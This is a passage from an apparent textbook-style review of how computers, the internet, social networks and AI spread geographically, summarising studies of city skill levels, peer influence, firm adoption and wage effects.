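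Suppose that 500 more skilled workers arrive in City A. Before computers, this would have reduced the return from 1.5 to 1.41. During the switch to computers, the return stays at 1.8 because firms respond by moving more of their workers to the new technique, raising the share of the workforce that uses it from 41 to 56 percent.

City A's larger rise is temporary. If computers become cheap enough that every firm in both cities switches, the return rises by 50 percent in each city, to 2.25 in City A and 3.0 in City B.

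Beaudry and colleagues also worked out a version of their model in which workers can move in response to wages and housing costs. It makes the same main predictions, and it also predicts that cities that start with a high proportion of skilled workers will become even more skilled.

### How well the predictions fit

Beaudry and colleagues tested the model on 217 metropolitan areas, mainly by comparing 1980 with 2000. They measured the supply of skill as the logarithm of the ratio of college-educated to other workers, counting each person with some college as half in each group. They measured the return to skill as the gap in log hourly pay between workers with exactly 16 and exactly 12 years of schooling, adjusted for experience, sex and other characteristics.

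They too used an old difference between cities as an instrument, in this case the share of 15- to 19-year-olds enrolled in school in 1880. All the estimates in this table account for each city's industries and population and are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Relationship | Direct estimate | Estimate using 1880 schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of skill in 1980 and PCs per worker in 2000 | 0.113 | 0.182 |
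| Return to skill in 1980 and PCs per worker in 2000 | −0.189 | −0.511 |
| Supply of skill in 1980 and rise in return to skill, 1980–2000 | 0.106 | 0.209 |

According to the direct estimates, a city with a 10 percent higher ratio of skilled to unskilled workers in 1980 had about 1.1 more PCs per 100 workers in 2000, and its return to skill rose by about one percentage point more. At the extremes, the college share in 1980 was 44 percent in Tallahassee, Florida, and 16 percent in Hickory. The estimates imply that graduates' relative pay rose about 15 percent more in a city like Tallahassee than in one like Hickory, a gap similar to the entire increase in the average city.

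The model also predicts that, during the transition, a larger supply of skilled workers will stop lowering the return to skill. In the 1940s and in 1980, returns were significantly lower in cities with more skilled workers. The slope of that relationship was −0.169 in 1980, but by 2000 it was −0.033 and not significantly different from zero. Also as the model predicts, cities with more PCs did not have a higher return in 2000.

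A long-standing trend in favour of educated cities could have produced some of these results, but Beaudry and colleagues found no sign that the return to skill rose faster in those cities between the 1940s and 1980. The earlier wage samples were small, so this test could have missed a modest trend. Computers could not have influenced the 1880 high school instrument, but cities with better schools in 1880 had a century to acquire other advantages, such as wealth or better-run companies.

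Other predictions fit the data less well. Skilled cities pulled further ahead in the share of workers with four-year degrees, but not in a broader measure of skill that includes people with some college. *Endogenous Skill Bias in Technology Adoption* (Beaudry, Doms and Lewis 2006), an earlier version of the study, predicted that unskilled wages would stay flat or fall as computers spread. Yet Doms reported that cities with many computers in 1990 had faster wage growth even among workers without a college education, though the difference was larger for graduates. Those cities may have had other advantages that raised everyone's pay, or computers may have helped less-educated workers in ways the model leaves out.

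The 2010 manuscript claimed support for all the main predictions, but the published version, *Should the personal computer be considered a technological revolution*, claims that the data fit many of them.

### Rival explanations

A simpler theory is that computers raise the demand for skill equally everywhere. In the example, this might raise the return to skill by 20 percent in both cities, to 1.8 in City A and 2.4 in City B. The model also predicts 1.8 for City A, so the two theories can be told apart only by comparing cities. The return rose more in educated cities, and the old link between plentiful skill and a low return largely disappeared, which is evidence against an equal rise.

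In a more flexible theory, falling PC prices make skilled workers more valuable, and firms in skilled cities buy more PCs because they employ more skilled workers. Beaudry and colleagues tried a wide range of realistic values in the standard version of this theory. None reproduced the pattern in the data, where the return to skill became less sensitive to the supply of skill. They acknowledge that this search is not a proof and that a more general version of the theory could include their own model as a special case.

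In 2001 the pay gap between college and high school graduates was 15 percentage points larger among people who used a computer at work than among people who did not. But the gap was no larger in cities where more people used computers, as it would have been if computers simply raised the return to college wherever they arrived. In the model, firms adopted computers most where skilled labor was cheap to begin with, and adoption only raised the return to college towards its level in other cities.

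Easier trade between cities could also have evened out returns if industries that need graduates had moved to places where graduates' wages were low, but Beaudry and colleagues found almost no such movement. Changes in cities' industries between 1980 and 2000 absorbed only about 2 percent of the initial differences in college share, an amount that could be due to chance. Trade also would not explain why firms in the same industry used more PCs in educated cities.

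### Large local industries and new kinds of jobs

The clustering of firms in the same industry may also have helped adoption. Using data on individual workers from 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997, Wheeler (2009) found in *Technology and industrial agglomeration* that workers in a wide range of industries were more likely to use computers if their industry was large in their metropolitan area. Doms and Lewis found only a weak relationship between a city's total size and its PC use, so having many firms in the same industry may matter more than being in a big city. Wheeler's result is a correlation, however, and an industry may have grown in a city because its firms there used computers well.

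Workers in large local industries also earned more. In the working-paper version, *Technology and industrial agglomeration* (2005), Wheeler found that most of this pay advantage remained after accounting for computer use.

Computers also changed where new kinds of jobs appeared. Berger and Frey (2016), in *Did the Computer Revolution shift the fortunes of U.S. cities*, tracked job titles that were new to official lists of occupations. In the 1970s, new titles tended to be in routine work. After 1980, they were mainly in work that required abstract skills, such as analysis and management. New jobs also shifted towards cities where many people already had those skills.

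The working-paper version, Berger and Frey's *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, covers 363 cities and explains the method. Official lists do not show how many people hold each new job, so Berger and Frey assumed that if 80 percent of the titles in an occupation were new, 80 percent of its workers in every city had new jobs. A city with many programmers therefore scores highly because programming has many new titles, and the scores partly reflect each city's mix of occupations. Finding the same pattern within broad groups of occupations reduces this concern but does not remove it.

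The link with computers is also indirect. Industries where more people used computers had more new job titles, and differences in computer use accounted for about a quarter of the variation in new job titles between industries in 2000. But new job titles can come from other inventions, such as medical scanners.

Two cities could buy similar numbers of PCs, use them differently, and see very different effects on employment. Berger and Frey cite research by the economists David Autor and David Dorn, who found that cities with a lot of routine work invested more in computers, which displaced workers such as clerks. Berger and Frey themselves found higher rates of computer use in cities with more abstract work, where computers helped create new jobs.

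### Whether the leading cities stayed ahead

Cities with many PCs per employee in 1990 usually still had many in 2002, and the correlation between the two years was 0.74. Over the same period, the number of areas whose PCs per 100 employees came within three of the Bay Area's figure rose from 5 to 10. Later figures from the same survey would be needed to tell whether or when the remaining gaps closed.

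The wage data extend beyond 2000. Cities with a larger supply of skill in 1980 later saw larger rises in the return to skill, and this link was stronger through 2006–08 (a coefficient of 0.170) than through 2000 (0.106). The return to skill also varied slightly more between cities in 2000 than in 1980, even though the old tendency for skilled cities to have lower returns had faded.

In the model, once nearly every firm has switched to computers, skilled workers should again cost less to hire where they are plentiful. This had not happened by 2006–08. The switch may have been incomplete, since there was still only about one PC for every two workers in 2000. Skilled workers may also make each other more productive when they work near one another, which could keep their pay high. The model leaves out this form of agglomeration.

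Berger and Frey found a similar shift in how cities fared. In the 1970s wages grew more slowly in cities that specialised in abstract work, but after 1980 those cities gained in wages, population and college graduates relative to others. Pottsville, Pennsylvania, which had depended on coal mining and textiles, was among the fastest cities to add new kinds of jobs before 1980 and among the slowest afterwards. Champaign, Illinois, which specialised early in abstract work, went from relatively slow to among the fastest.

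## Home computers and online networks: influence between neighbours and friends

Doms and Lewis found only weak evidence that workers who changed jobs spread the use of PCs. Home computers and online networks offer a better test of whether people pick up a technology from one another. Households choose what to buy, whereas office workers use what their employer provides. Online networks also record when each person joined and who their friends are.

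### First computers at home

*Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers* (Goolsbee and Klenow, 2002) examined 110,000 American households in 1997, when many homes still had no computer. After accounting for many individual characteristics, it found that people were more likely to buy their first computer if a high share of households in their area already had one, or if a large share of their friends and family did.

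Looking only at first purchases helps with part of the reflection problem, because new buyers could not have influenced existing owners' earlier decisions to buy. But a city could have many owners and many new buyers for the same reason, such as good schools or a local taste for gadgets. Goolsbee and Klenow ran further tests and concluded that shared traits and features of the area were unlikely to explain the pattern.

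The influence seemed to come mainly from experienced people who used their computers a lot. It was strongly linked to email and the internet, but not to any particular type of software. Experienced users can teach others, and email becomes more useful as more friends have it, an effect economists call a network externality.

Cheap, reliable local internet service might produce such a specific pattern, because it would encourage computer owners to use email and give everyone else a reason to buy one. A general taste for gadgets would not easily produce it.

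### One adopting friend or several

In a 2007 article, *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy distinguished simple from complex contagions. In a simple contagion, contact with one adopter is enough for someone to adopt, as in Hägerstrand's basic simulation. In a complex contagion, people adopt only after several of their friends have. Online networks plausibly spread by complex contagion, since there is little point in joining one to talk to a single person.

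The difference matters most for friendships between distant places. Suppose two towns, West and East, each have six people living in a row, and everyone is friends with the people one or two doors away. The only friendship between the towns joins the third person in West to the third person in East. The first two people in West have already adopted. In each round, everyone with enough friends who have adopted adopts too.

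| Round | One friend is enough: West | One friend is enough: East | Two friends needed: West | Two friends needed: East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If people adopt once one friend has, everyone in both towns has adopted after four rounds. If they wait for two friends, the technology still reaches everyone in West, because close neighbours there share friends. It never reaches East, because the one person there with a friend in West has only one friend who has adopted. West becomes a hot spot and East a cold spot, although the people in the two towns are identical.

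A second friendship between the towns would not change this. If both friendships led to the same person in East, that person would adopt, but nobody else there would have two adopting friends. It takes at least three friendships between the towns. For example, if the third person in East has two friends in West and the fourth person has one, the third adopts, then the fourth, and then the rest of the town.

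The best way to start adoption in a new place therefore depends on the kind of contagion. Beginning with people who know many others in different places is reasonable if one contact is enough for someone to adopt, but a group of friends is a better start if people need several contacts. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), a simulation of firms adopting digital technology, found that starting with well-connected firms, or firms that bridged separate groups, worked far better than starting with a cluster. But firms in the sparse network it simulated did not need reinforcement from several adopters, so the result does not apply to complex contagion in the strict sense.

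### Twitter in 408 American cities

Twitter, now called X, began in San Francisco in March 2006. *Modeling the adoption of innovations* (Toole, Cha and González, 2011) examines when and where its first 3.5 million American users signed up, from a few weeks after the launch to August 2009. The analysis is limited to the 408 cities with at least 1,000 users, which accounted for about 65 percent of the total.

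They measured when Twitter reached "critical mass" in each city, which they defined as 13.5 percent of the users who had joined there by August 2009. Cities around San Francisco were among the first, but so were some suburbs of Boston, on the other side of the country. College towns such as Ann Arbor, Michigan, followed, then large cities such as Los Angeles and Denver, and finally more suburban and rural places. The measure captures only timing, so a city where few people ever joined could still reach critical mass early.

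Toole and colleagues did not have data on who knew whom, so they simulated the friendships. The chance of a friendship fell by about 56 percent each time the distance doubled, up to about 1,000 kilometres, and then stayed roughly constant. Each simulated person had about seven friends who could influence them. In every period, each adopter had a chance β of persuading each friend who had not yet joined. Someone with k adopting friends therefore joined with probability

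$$1-(1-\beta)^k$$

If β is 5 percent, a person with one adopting friend has a 5 percent chance of joining, and a person with three has a chance of about 14 percent. This is a simple contagion because one adopting friend can be enough. In the simulation, friends were three times as likely to persuade "early adopters" as other people. Toole and colleagues set the share of early adopters in each city to match the real data.

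Simulations of Twitter's spread matched the timing of critical mass in most cities only when early adopters tended to befriend other early adopters and people tended to befriend those living nearby. With both preferences, almost all the early adopters formed one connected network, so Twitter could spread among them without going through people who were harder to persuade. When the simulations had the right number of early adopters in each city but neither preference, nearly all the cities reached critical mass at the same time.

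Toole and colleagues classified users as early adopters by when they joined Twitter, so the simulation started with information about which cities had joined early. This makes the match less impressive. The comparison between versions is more informative, because the version without local friendships used the same information and still got the timing wrong.

Word of mouth also did not explain the later growth. The simulation followed national adoption closely for about 120 weeks, then fell far short when the news media began to cover Twitter heavily. The talk show host Oprah Winfrey, for example, joined live on air in April 2009. Toole and colleagues added a media source to the simulation that could reach everyone at once, with an influence proportional to the amount of news coverage. They estimated that the media increased the number of users two- to fourfold, which would mean that half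 to three quarters of users joined because of the media.

That estimate attributes to the media everything that word of mouth could not explain, so it would also include the effects of improvements to Twitter or the spread of smartphones. Coverage was also partly a result of adoption, since journalists took little interest until Twitter had many users. In another version of the simulation, coverage grew with the number of adopters and jumped at random to represent events such as a celebrity joining. This produced a curve with a similar shape, but no version could predict when such events would happen.

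### iWiW in Hungary

Toole and colleagues had to simulate friendships, but data from iWiW, a Hungarian social network, include real ones. The network opened in 2002, became Hungary's most visited website, lost its lead to Facebook in 2010 and closed in 2014. About 3 million people joined, 30 percent of the population. Until 2012, new users needed an invitation from a member. *Urban hierarchy and spatial diffusion over the innovation life cycle* (2021) used records of 2.6 million of these invitations to trace how iWiW spread between 2,555 towns and villages.

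Lengyel, Di Clemente and colleagues (2018), in *The role of geography in the complex diffusion of innovations*, followed iWiW from its launch to 2012. They began with the Bass model, a standard way to forecast sales of new products:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=(p+qy)(1-y)$$

Here y is the share of eventual users who have already joined. The number p stands for influences that do not depend on existing users, such as advertising, and q stands for imitation. For the whole country, p was 0.00016 a month and q was 0.108. At the start, 0.016 percent of the remaining people joined each month, rising to about 5.4 percent once half had joined. With these values, the number of new users per month peaks about 60 months after launch, in 2007.

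iWiW spread from Budapest to the largest towns first, even distant ones, and then from those towns to smaller places nearby. Towns where adoption peaked early were not clustered together on the map. Invitations became more local over time, as the table shows.

| Users, in order of joining | Fall in the chance of an invitation when distance doubled |
|---|---|
| First 2.5% | 19% |
| Next 13.5% | 41% |
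| Remaining 84% | 53% |

This is consistent with the finding of Comin and colleagues that distance matters less as a technology spreads. They measured how much distance held back adoption, while the iWiW figures describe how far each invitation travelled. Once every region has some users, most people can get an invitation from someone nearby, so invitations travel shorter distances even as remote places catch up.

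Among towns with more than 10,000 people, larger towns tended to have more early users per resident. This advantage was modest when Lengyel and colleagues included smaller places. Doubling a town's population multiplied the number of people in the second group to join by about 2.1, and the number in the last group by 2.0. The number of very first users was multiplied by only about 1.6, but that calculation leaves out towns with no users at this stage. Many of those towns were small, so the figure understates the advantage of size.

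Lengyel and colleagues then simulated adoption on a sample of 300,000 real users and their friendships. Each month, a person's chance of joining was p plus q times the share of their friends who had joined. With the national values of p and q, someone with two out of five friends on iWiW had a 4.3 percent chance of joining that month. They call this complex contagion because the share of friends matters. It is a milder form than in the example of West and East, since even one friend on iWiW adds to a person's chance of joining.

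The simulation reproduced the national curve well but was less accurate for individual towns. On average, it predicted the peak of adoption about five months too early. Its predictions were too early in most small towns and too late in large ones. In large towns, people who joined early were mostly friends with others who joined early and were only loosely connected to those who joined late. The simulation assumed that everyone was equally easy to persuade, so it missed these groups. Real early users also had more distant friends than early users in the simulation.

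Modellers could correct this by labelling some people as early adopters, as Toole and colleagues did for Twitter. Lengyel and colleagues object that nobody knows who the early adopters are until adoption has happened, so these labels can't be used to predict it. They suggest using town size instead, because it is known in advance.

The invitations are also weaker evidence of influence than they may seem. Someone who heard about iWiW on television still had to find a member to invite them, so an invitation does not prove that a friend persuaded them to join. The invitation requirement also means that p cannot simply measure the effect of advertising. Lengyel and colleagues used the friendships that existed at the end of the period, some of which people may have formed through iWiW.

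Towns that joined iWiW early also left it early. When Facebook arrived, users in large towns left first, while some small villages stayed active for longer. People with many friends on iWiW tended to leave when about half of their nearby friends had gone, even though most of their distant friends were still there. Large towns were therefore early to try new networks, first iWiW and then Facebook.

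### What lost phones reveal about influence

Even with records of friendships, researchers can mistake similarity between friends for influence. Two friends who are both Apple enthusiasts may buy the new iPhone in the same week because both were waiting for it. Researchers can again solve this problem with an instrument, here something that leads one friend to buy a phone but affects the other only through the first friend's purchase.

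Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Effects in Product Adoption*, used lost and broken phones to study how friends influence phone purchases. Their Facebook data covered American adults over four weeks in May 2016 and showed who was friends with whom and what model of phone each person used. A computer program searched public posts and found about 65,000 people a week who said they had lost or broken their phone. About 9 percent of them got a new phone that same week, compared with about 1 percent of all users.

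Suppose two groups of a million people each have similar friends, except that everyone in the first group has a friend who has just lost a phone and nobody in the second does. If losing a phone raises the chance of buying one by 8 percentage points, the first group's friends buy 80,000 extra phones. If the first group then buys 32 more phones than the second in the following week, one friend's purchase raises a person's chance of buying a phone that week by 32/80,000, or 0.04 percentage points.

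Bailey and colleagues found an effect of this size, which raises the usual weekly chance of buying a phone, about 1 percent, by about a twenty-fifth. They needed a lot of data to detect it. A million people buy more than 9,000 phones in an ordinary week, and that number varies by about 100 through chance alone, which would hide the difference of 32 in the example. Their sample had 329 million observations, each covering one person in one week.

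The method fails if people whose friends lose phones were already more likely to buy a phone. Careless people may have careless friends, for example, or a group may lose several phones on the same trip to the beach. Bailey and colleagues therefore accounted for how many of a person's friends had posted about lost phones over the previous year. They found no sign that friends lost phones at the same time. After this adjustment, people whose friends had just lost phones did not look more likely to buy one, judging by characteristics such as their age and the age of their current phone.

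They also repeated the analysis using purchases made when phone contracts ended. Many American contracts lasted two years, and customers often upgraded at the end. A friend's purchase at that point raised a person's own chance of buying by 0.022 percentage points, a smaller but similar effect.

The influence lasted, and over four months one friend's purchase raised a person's own chance of buying by 0.6 percentage points, from 14.8 percent. Multiplied by the average user's 322 friends, that comes to nearly two extra phones for each one bought. This seems too high for purchases in general. The estimate comes from people who replaced phones after announcing a loss, and they may influence their friends more than other buyers do.

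Friends who lived nearby had a larger effect than distant ones, so this kind of influence would produce geographic clusters. The effect was strongest for phones of the same brand, especially cheaper and less familiar ones, which suggests people were learning from their friends. If they had mainly wanted to keep up with their friends, expensive iPhones should have had the largest effect. Network externalities may also have contributed, since iPhone owners could video-call one another with FaceTime.

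This is much better evidence of peer influence than the home computer survey or the simulations. But most people in the study already had a smartphone and were replacing it. The results do not show how much a friend's example matters to someone who has never used the technology, or whether such influence can bring it to a place where hardly anyone has it.

### AI adoption among linked firms

For AI, most of the evidence on peer effects concerns firms. *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (Dahlke, Beck and colleagues, 2023) used text from 1.1 million company websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, collected in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The study counted a firm as an adopter if its site described AI as part of its own work, for example in its products or staff. Only 1.5 percent of firms qualified. For 380,805 firms, the study used links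 between their websites as a rough record of which firms dealt with each other.

In some regions, up to 6 percent of firms had any AI content on their websites, while in others almost none did. Munich and Hamburg differed widely, although both are large, rich cities. Some smaller cities stood out because they had a national AI research centre.

A firm was more likely to have adopted AI if many other firms in its region or industry had, if more of its links led to firms with detailed AI knowledge, and if it had many connections within the network of firms involved with AI. The published estimates use different scales, so the table converts four of them to the effect of a typical difference between firms (one standard deviation).

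| Feature of the firm | Approximate rise in the chance of having adopted AI |
|---|---|
| Share of adopters in its industry | 0.6 percentage points |
| Connections within the AI network | 0.5 points |
| Share of adopters in its region | 0.2 points |
| Share of links that are two-way links to firms with detailed AI knowledge | 0.1 points |

By this comparison, a firm's industry mattered more than its region. Direct links to firms with AI knowledge were about as strongly associated with adoption when those firms were far away as when they were nearby. Many of these links connected distant AI centres, and few reached the places in between.

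Only 4 percent of firms had any link to a firm with AI knowledge, and far fewer had several. Adopters were mostly linked to one another and were not central in the wider business network. Dahlke and colleagues suggest that this closed group may have slowed the spread of AI. If firms need to see several others succeed with AI before they try it, most were as isolated as the people of East.

These findings do not show that one firm influenced another. Two firms may link to each other because both already work on AI. The measure of connections may also be biased towards adopters, because it includes their links to firms that do not use AI. A survey of almost 1,400 Swiss firms provided a check on the website data, but it could not establish cause either.

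### Telling firms what their competitors do

Experiments can give stronger evidence of cause by changing what firms believe about their competitors. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Innovation Race*, using a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms. Most firms underestimated how many of their competitors used advanced technologies, and learning the true figure made them plan to use more robots. A firm's planned adoption of robotics rose by 0.735 points for each extra percentage point of competitors it expected to adopt advanced technologies. The experiment found no significant effect on AI, though it could have missed a modest one.

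A larger experiment did find that firms planned to invest more in AI after learning how many similar firms had done so. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries. They asked each firm to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for the other three. Baumann and colleagues then gave a random half of the firms the true figures. Those firms planned to put 10.1 percent of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3 percent for the rest.

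Every firm in the informed half received both the domestic and the foreign figure, but the effects of the two can be estimated separately because firms had made different mistakes. Firms gave the new information a weight of about a third, so a firm that guessed 10 percent for its own country when the truth was 30 would raise its estimate to about 17 percent. If its foreign guess was already right, its foreign estimate would hardly change. Such firms can then be compared with others that had been wrong mainly about foreign firms.

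Each extra percentage point of domestic competitors that a firm believed were investing in AI raised the share of its own investment planned for AI by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. The 0.57 should not be used as β in the multiplier 1/(1 − β), because it relates a share of firms to a share of a firm's budget.

Firms may follow domestic competitors because they fear losing customers to them, or because firms in similar conditions are a better guide to whether AI will be profitable. The effect was stronger in markets not dominated by a few firms, which supports the first explanation without ruling out the second. Either way, influence that stops at national borders could help keep some countries behind others. The experiment did not test whether this influence also weakens between regions of the same country.

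In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff followed German firms for a year after telling some of them how AI had raised productivity or how many firms in their industry used it. The informed firms raised their estimates of what AI could do, and those whose respondent had a lot of authority over decisions were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. This is evidence that information can change what firms do as well as what they plan, but some of the information came from research on productivity rather than from the example of other firms.

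## Business use of the internet in American cities and counties

American businesses began connecting to the internet in large numbers in 1995, and people soon disagreed about which places would gain most. The journalist Frances Cairncross predicted in *The Death of Distance* (1997) that the falling cost of long-distance communication would probably shape society more than anything else over the coming decades. On this view, a factory in a remote town had more to gain than an office in a big city, because it had fewer suppliers and customers nearby. Others expected cities to lead, because they had faster connections, more technicians for hire and more firms to learn from.

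Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003), in *How did Location Affect Adoption of the Commercial Internet?*, tested the two predictions against each other. Both start from the same rule, that a business adopts a use of the internet if

$$B(x)-C(x)>0$$

If remote businesses gain most from the internet, the benefit of adopting it falls faster than the cost as places get larger. If cities make adoption cheaper, the cost falls faster.

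Each prediction could be right about a different use of the internet. Setting up email costs about the same anywhere. But a firm has to adapt an online purchasing system to its own stock records and accounts, and people who can do that may be easier to find in a city. Forman and colleagues therefore expected city size to matter more for difficult uses than for simple ones.

### Basic and advanced use

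Forman and colleagues took their data from the Harte-Hanks survey, which Doms and Lewis had used to count PCs. The sample has 86,879 commercial sites with more than 100 employees, about half of all American sites of that size. Interviews ran from June 1998 to December 2000, and the researchers adjusted the answers to estimate use at the end of 2000. They left out government and non-profit sites, and the results don't directly cover small businesses, which used the internet less.

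Basic use means email, browsing and simple document sharing. Advanced use means projects that change how a firm works, such as ordering from suppliers online or running company-wide planning software over the internet. A site generally needed at least two signs of such projects to count as an advanced user. This threshold is partly arbitrary, but slightly different thresholds gave similar results.

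By the end of 2000, 88.6 percent of business sites used the internet at least at a basic level, and 12.6 percent used it at an advanced level. The table shows the rates by type of place.

| Type of place | Basic use | Advanced use |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas above 1 million people | 90.4% | 14.7% |
| Metropolitan areas of 250,000 to 1 million | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Metropolitan areas below 250,000 | 75.5% | 9.9% |
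| Rural areas | 85.1% | 10.6% |

Large metropolitan areas led on both measures, and small cities came last, behind rural areas. Among large metropolitan areas, advanced use ranged from 18.3 percent of sites around Denver to 9.0 percent in Las Vegas. New York, the largest, had 13.5 percent and ranked 33rd of 49.

### Moving a site from Chicago to Peoria

These averages do not show whether being in a city makes a business more likely to adopt. Big cities have more banks, media companies and head offices, which might use the internet heavily wherever they were. In a 2004 summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Forman and colleagues asked whether the same site's chance of adopting would change if it moved from Chicago to Peoria, a much smaller city in Illinois.

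Suppose 30 percent of financial firms and 8 percent of shops have advanced use, wherever they are. A big city where 30 percent of sites are financial firms and the rest are shops will have a rate of 14.6 percent. A small city where only 10 percent are financial firms will have a rate of 10.2 percent. The gap of 4.4 percentage points is entirely a composition effect, because a bank or a shop is equally likely to have advanced use in either city.

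To separate the two influences, Forman and colleagues estimated each site's chance of adoption with a probit model:

$$P(\text{adopt})=\Phi(a_{\text{industry}}+b_{\text{place}}+c\cdot\text{other features})$$

The function Φ turns the total score into a probability between 0 and 1. The other features include the number of employees and whether the site belongs to a larger firm. The term b is the part of the score that changes if a site moves and everything else about it stays the same.

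The next table compares each type of metropolitan area with rural areas, in percentage points. "Raw" is the difference between the averages above, and "adjusted" is the difference between otherwise similar sites. An asterisk marks adjusted differences that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Compared with rural areas | Basic, raw | Basic, adjusted | Advanced, raw | Advanced, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
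| Above 1 million people | +5.3 | −0.6 | +4.1 | +1.1* |
| 250,000 to 1 million | −0.2 | −1.1* | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Below 250,000 | −9.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.4 |

The big-city lead in basic use, meaning email and browsing, disappears when similar sites are compared. Rural sites were, if anything, about one percentage point more likely to have them, a negligible difference when nearly nine in ten sites did. Big-city sites still led by about one point in advanced use, a modest but real advantage given the average of 12.6 percent.

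Forman and colleagues attribute most of the raw gaps to industry mix. Large metropolitan areas had 27.5 percent of their sites in the quarter of industries that adopted most, compared with 19.0 percent in small cities. But when they averaged the estimated effects of industry across the sites in each type of place, large and small areas differed by only 3.3 points for basic use and 0.4 points for advanced use, compared with raw gaps of 15 and 5 points. The exact share due to industry mix is uncertain because the adjustment also covers site size and several other features, and the two calculations weight the sample differently.

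A site's industry still predicted its adoption better than its location did. Adding location to a model of advanced use that already included industry raised the model's fit only from 0.059 to 0.067, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. Industry and location together left most of the variation in advanced use unexplained.

Firms that planned to use the internet are unlikely to have moved to cities first, because its commercial growth surprised most of them. Forman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 23,436 sites that had been in the survey since before 1995. The estimated effects of place on advanced use were almost identical to the original estimates, with a correlation of 0.997. A harder problem, as in the PC study, is that two sites in the same industry may do different work.

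### Where the city advantage came from

The advantage for advanced use was not spread evenly across industries. In the quarter of industries that adopted most, being in a large metropolitan area rather than a rural one raised the chance of advanced use by about 4 points. In other industries the effect was about 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. (Forman and colleagues write that the extra effect in leading industries was 20 percent, but two columns of their table appear to have changed places, and the figure that fits the rest of their results is 3.8 points.)

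This comparison probably exaggerates the contrast, because the leading industries were chosen by how much they adopted. With a separate list of 15 industries that used information technology heavily, the extra effect was 1.9 points, and the evidence for it was weaker.

Forman and colleagues attribute big cities' advantage to the lower cost of adapting the internet to a firm's own needs. Big cities have more contract programmers, consultants and other specialists, which makes difficult projects cheaper but makes little difference to email. Firms with their own programmers should therefore depend less on being in a big city. The table shows a hypothetical project worth $60,000 to the firm.

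| | Large city | Small town |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that must hire contractors | Costs $50,000, goes ahead | Costs $90,000, does not |
| Firm whose own programmers have time to spare | Costs $40,000, goes ahead | Costs $40,000, goes ahead |

Having programmers and being in a city are substitutes. The firm adopts the internet if it has either advantage, so adding the other does not change its decision.

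Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2006), in *Understanding the Inputs into Innovation*, looked for this pattern in the same survey. They examined projects inside a single site, such as letting staff look up stock or accounts through a web browser. Sites in firms with more programmers were more likely to have such projects. In-house resources made more difference outside big cities than inside them, which they also reported in the version published in 2008. Programmers at a firm's other sites helped too, so a branch in a small town could draw on staff elsewhere in the company.

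The survey did not record what firms bought from contractors, so the evidence that city specialists were the cause is indirect. It also counted programmers without measuring their skill. Firms with complicated computing needs may both hire more programmers and take on more projects, but this would presumably be true in cities too, while the specialist explanation accounts for why programmers mattered more outside them.

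In the 2003 study, being in a big city raised the chance of advanced internet use by about 2.5 percentage points for sites that belonged to a larger firm, but by only 0.2 points for independent sites. Large firms had the means to manage without city specialists, but they also had more freedom to use them. A firm with several sites can choose where to put a difficult project, and many seem to have chosen a city.

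### Wages in 163 prosperous counties

By 2000 the internet had reached businesses almost everywhere. In *The Internet and Local Wages*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) asked whether it had also helped poorer places catch up. They found that advanced internet use was associated with substantially faster wage growth in only 6 percent of counties, all already prosperous. Elsewhere, advanced use and wage growth appeared unrelated.

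The working-paper version, *The Internet and Local Wages* (2009), describes the method. It covers 2,743 counties, including nearly all urban and suburban ones, and compares average pay in 1995, before most businesses had the internet, with average pay in 2000. In simplified form, the main equation is

$$\ln w_{2000}-\ln w_{1995}=\beta A+\varphi(A\times H)+\alpha X+\varepsilon$$

Here w is the average weekly wage and A is the share of sites with advanced internet use in 2000. H is 1 for counties that had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that made or used a lot of information technology. It is 0 for all others. X stands for other influences, such as migration, age and internet use at home, and ε stands for everything the equation leaves out.

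The number β measures how wage growth varied with advanced internet use in ordinary counties, and φ measures how much stronger that link was in the leading ones. The estimate of φ was positive and large, whereas a negative φ would have fit the hope that the internet helped other places catch up.

| | 163 leading counties | 2,580 other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, 1995–2000 | 28.6% | 20.5% |
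| Part linked to advanced internet use | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Remaining growth | 22.1 points | 20.3 points |

Wages grew 8.1 percentage points more in the leading counties than elsewhere, and by these figures advanced internet use accounts for 6.3 of those points. Forman and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it explains over half. On average, 13.5 percent of sites in the leading counties had advanced use, so each extra percentage point of sites with advanced use went with roughly half a point more wage growth over the five years.

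The leading counties were few but held 42 percent of the American population. They included places beyond the famous technology centres, and removing Santa Clara or San Francisco from the data did not change the overall result. Some leading counties, such as those that include Huntsville, Alabama, and Kalamazoo, Michigan, had below-average wage growth despite a lot of advanced internet use.

Neither basic internet use nor the number of PCs per employee was significantly linked to wage growth, and accounting for both hardly changed its estimated link with advanced internet use. Basic use may have been too common by 2000 to distinguish one county from another.

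### Did the internet cause the faster growth?

Prosperous counties might have pulled ahead in the late 1990s anyway, and firms with growing payrolls might have had more money for internet projects. Forman and colleagues checked whether the counties with a lot of advanced internet use in 2000 were already pulling ahead before the internet arrived. They found no such link in any year from 1991 to 1995. The link first appeared in 1996, just after businesses began to invest heavily in the internet.

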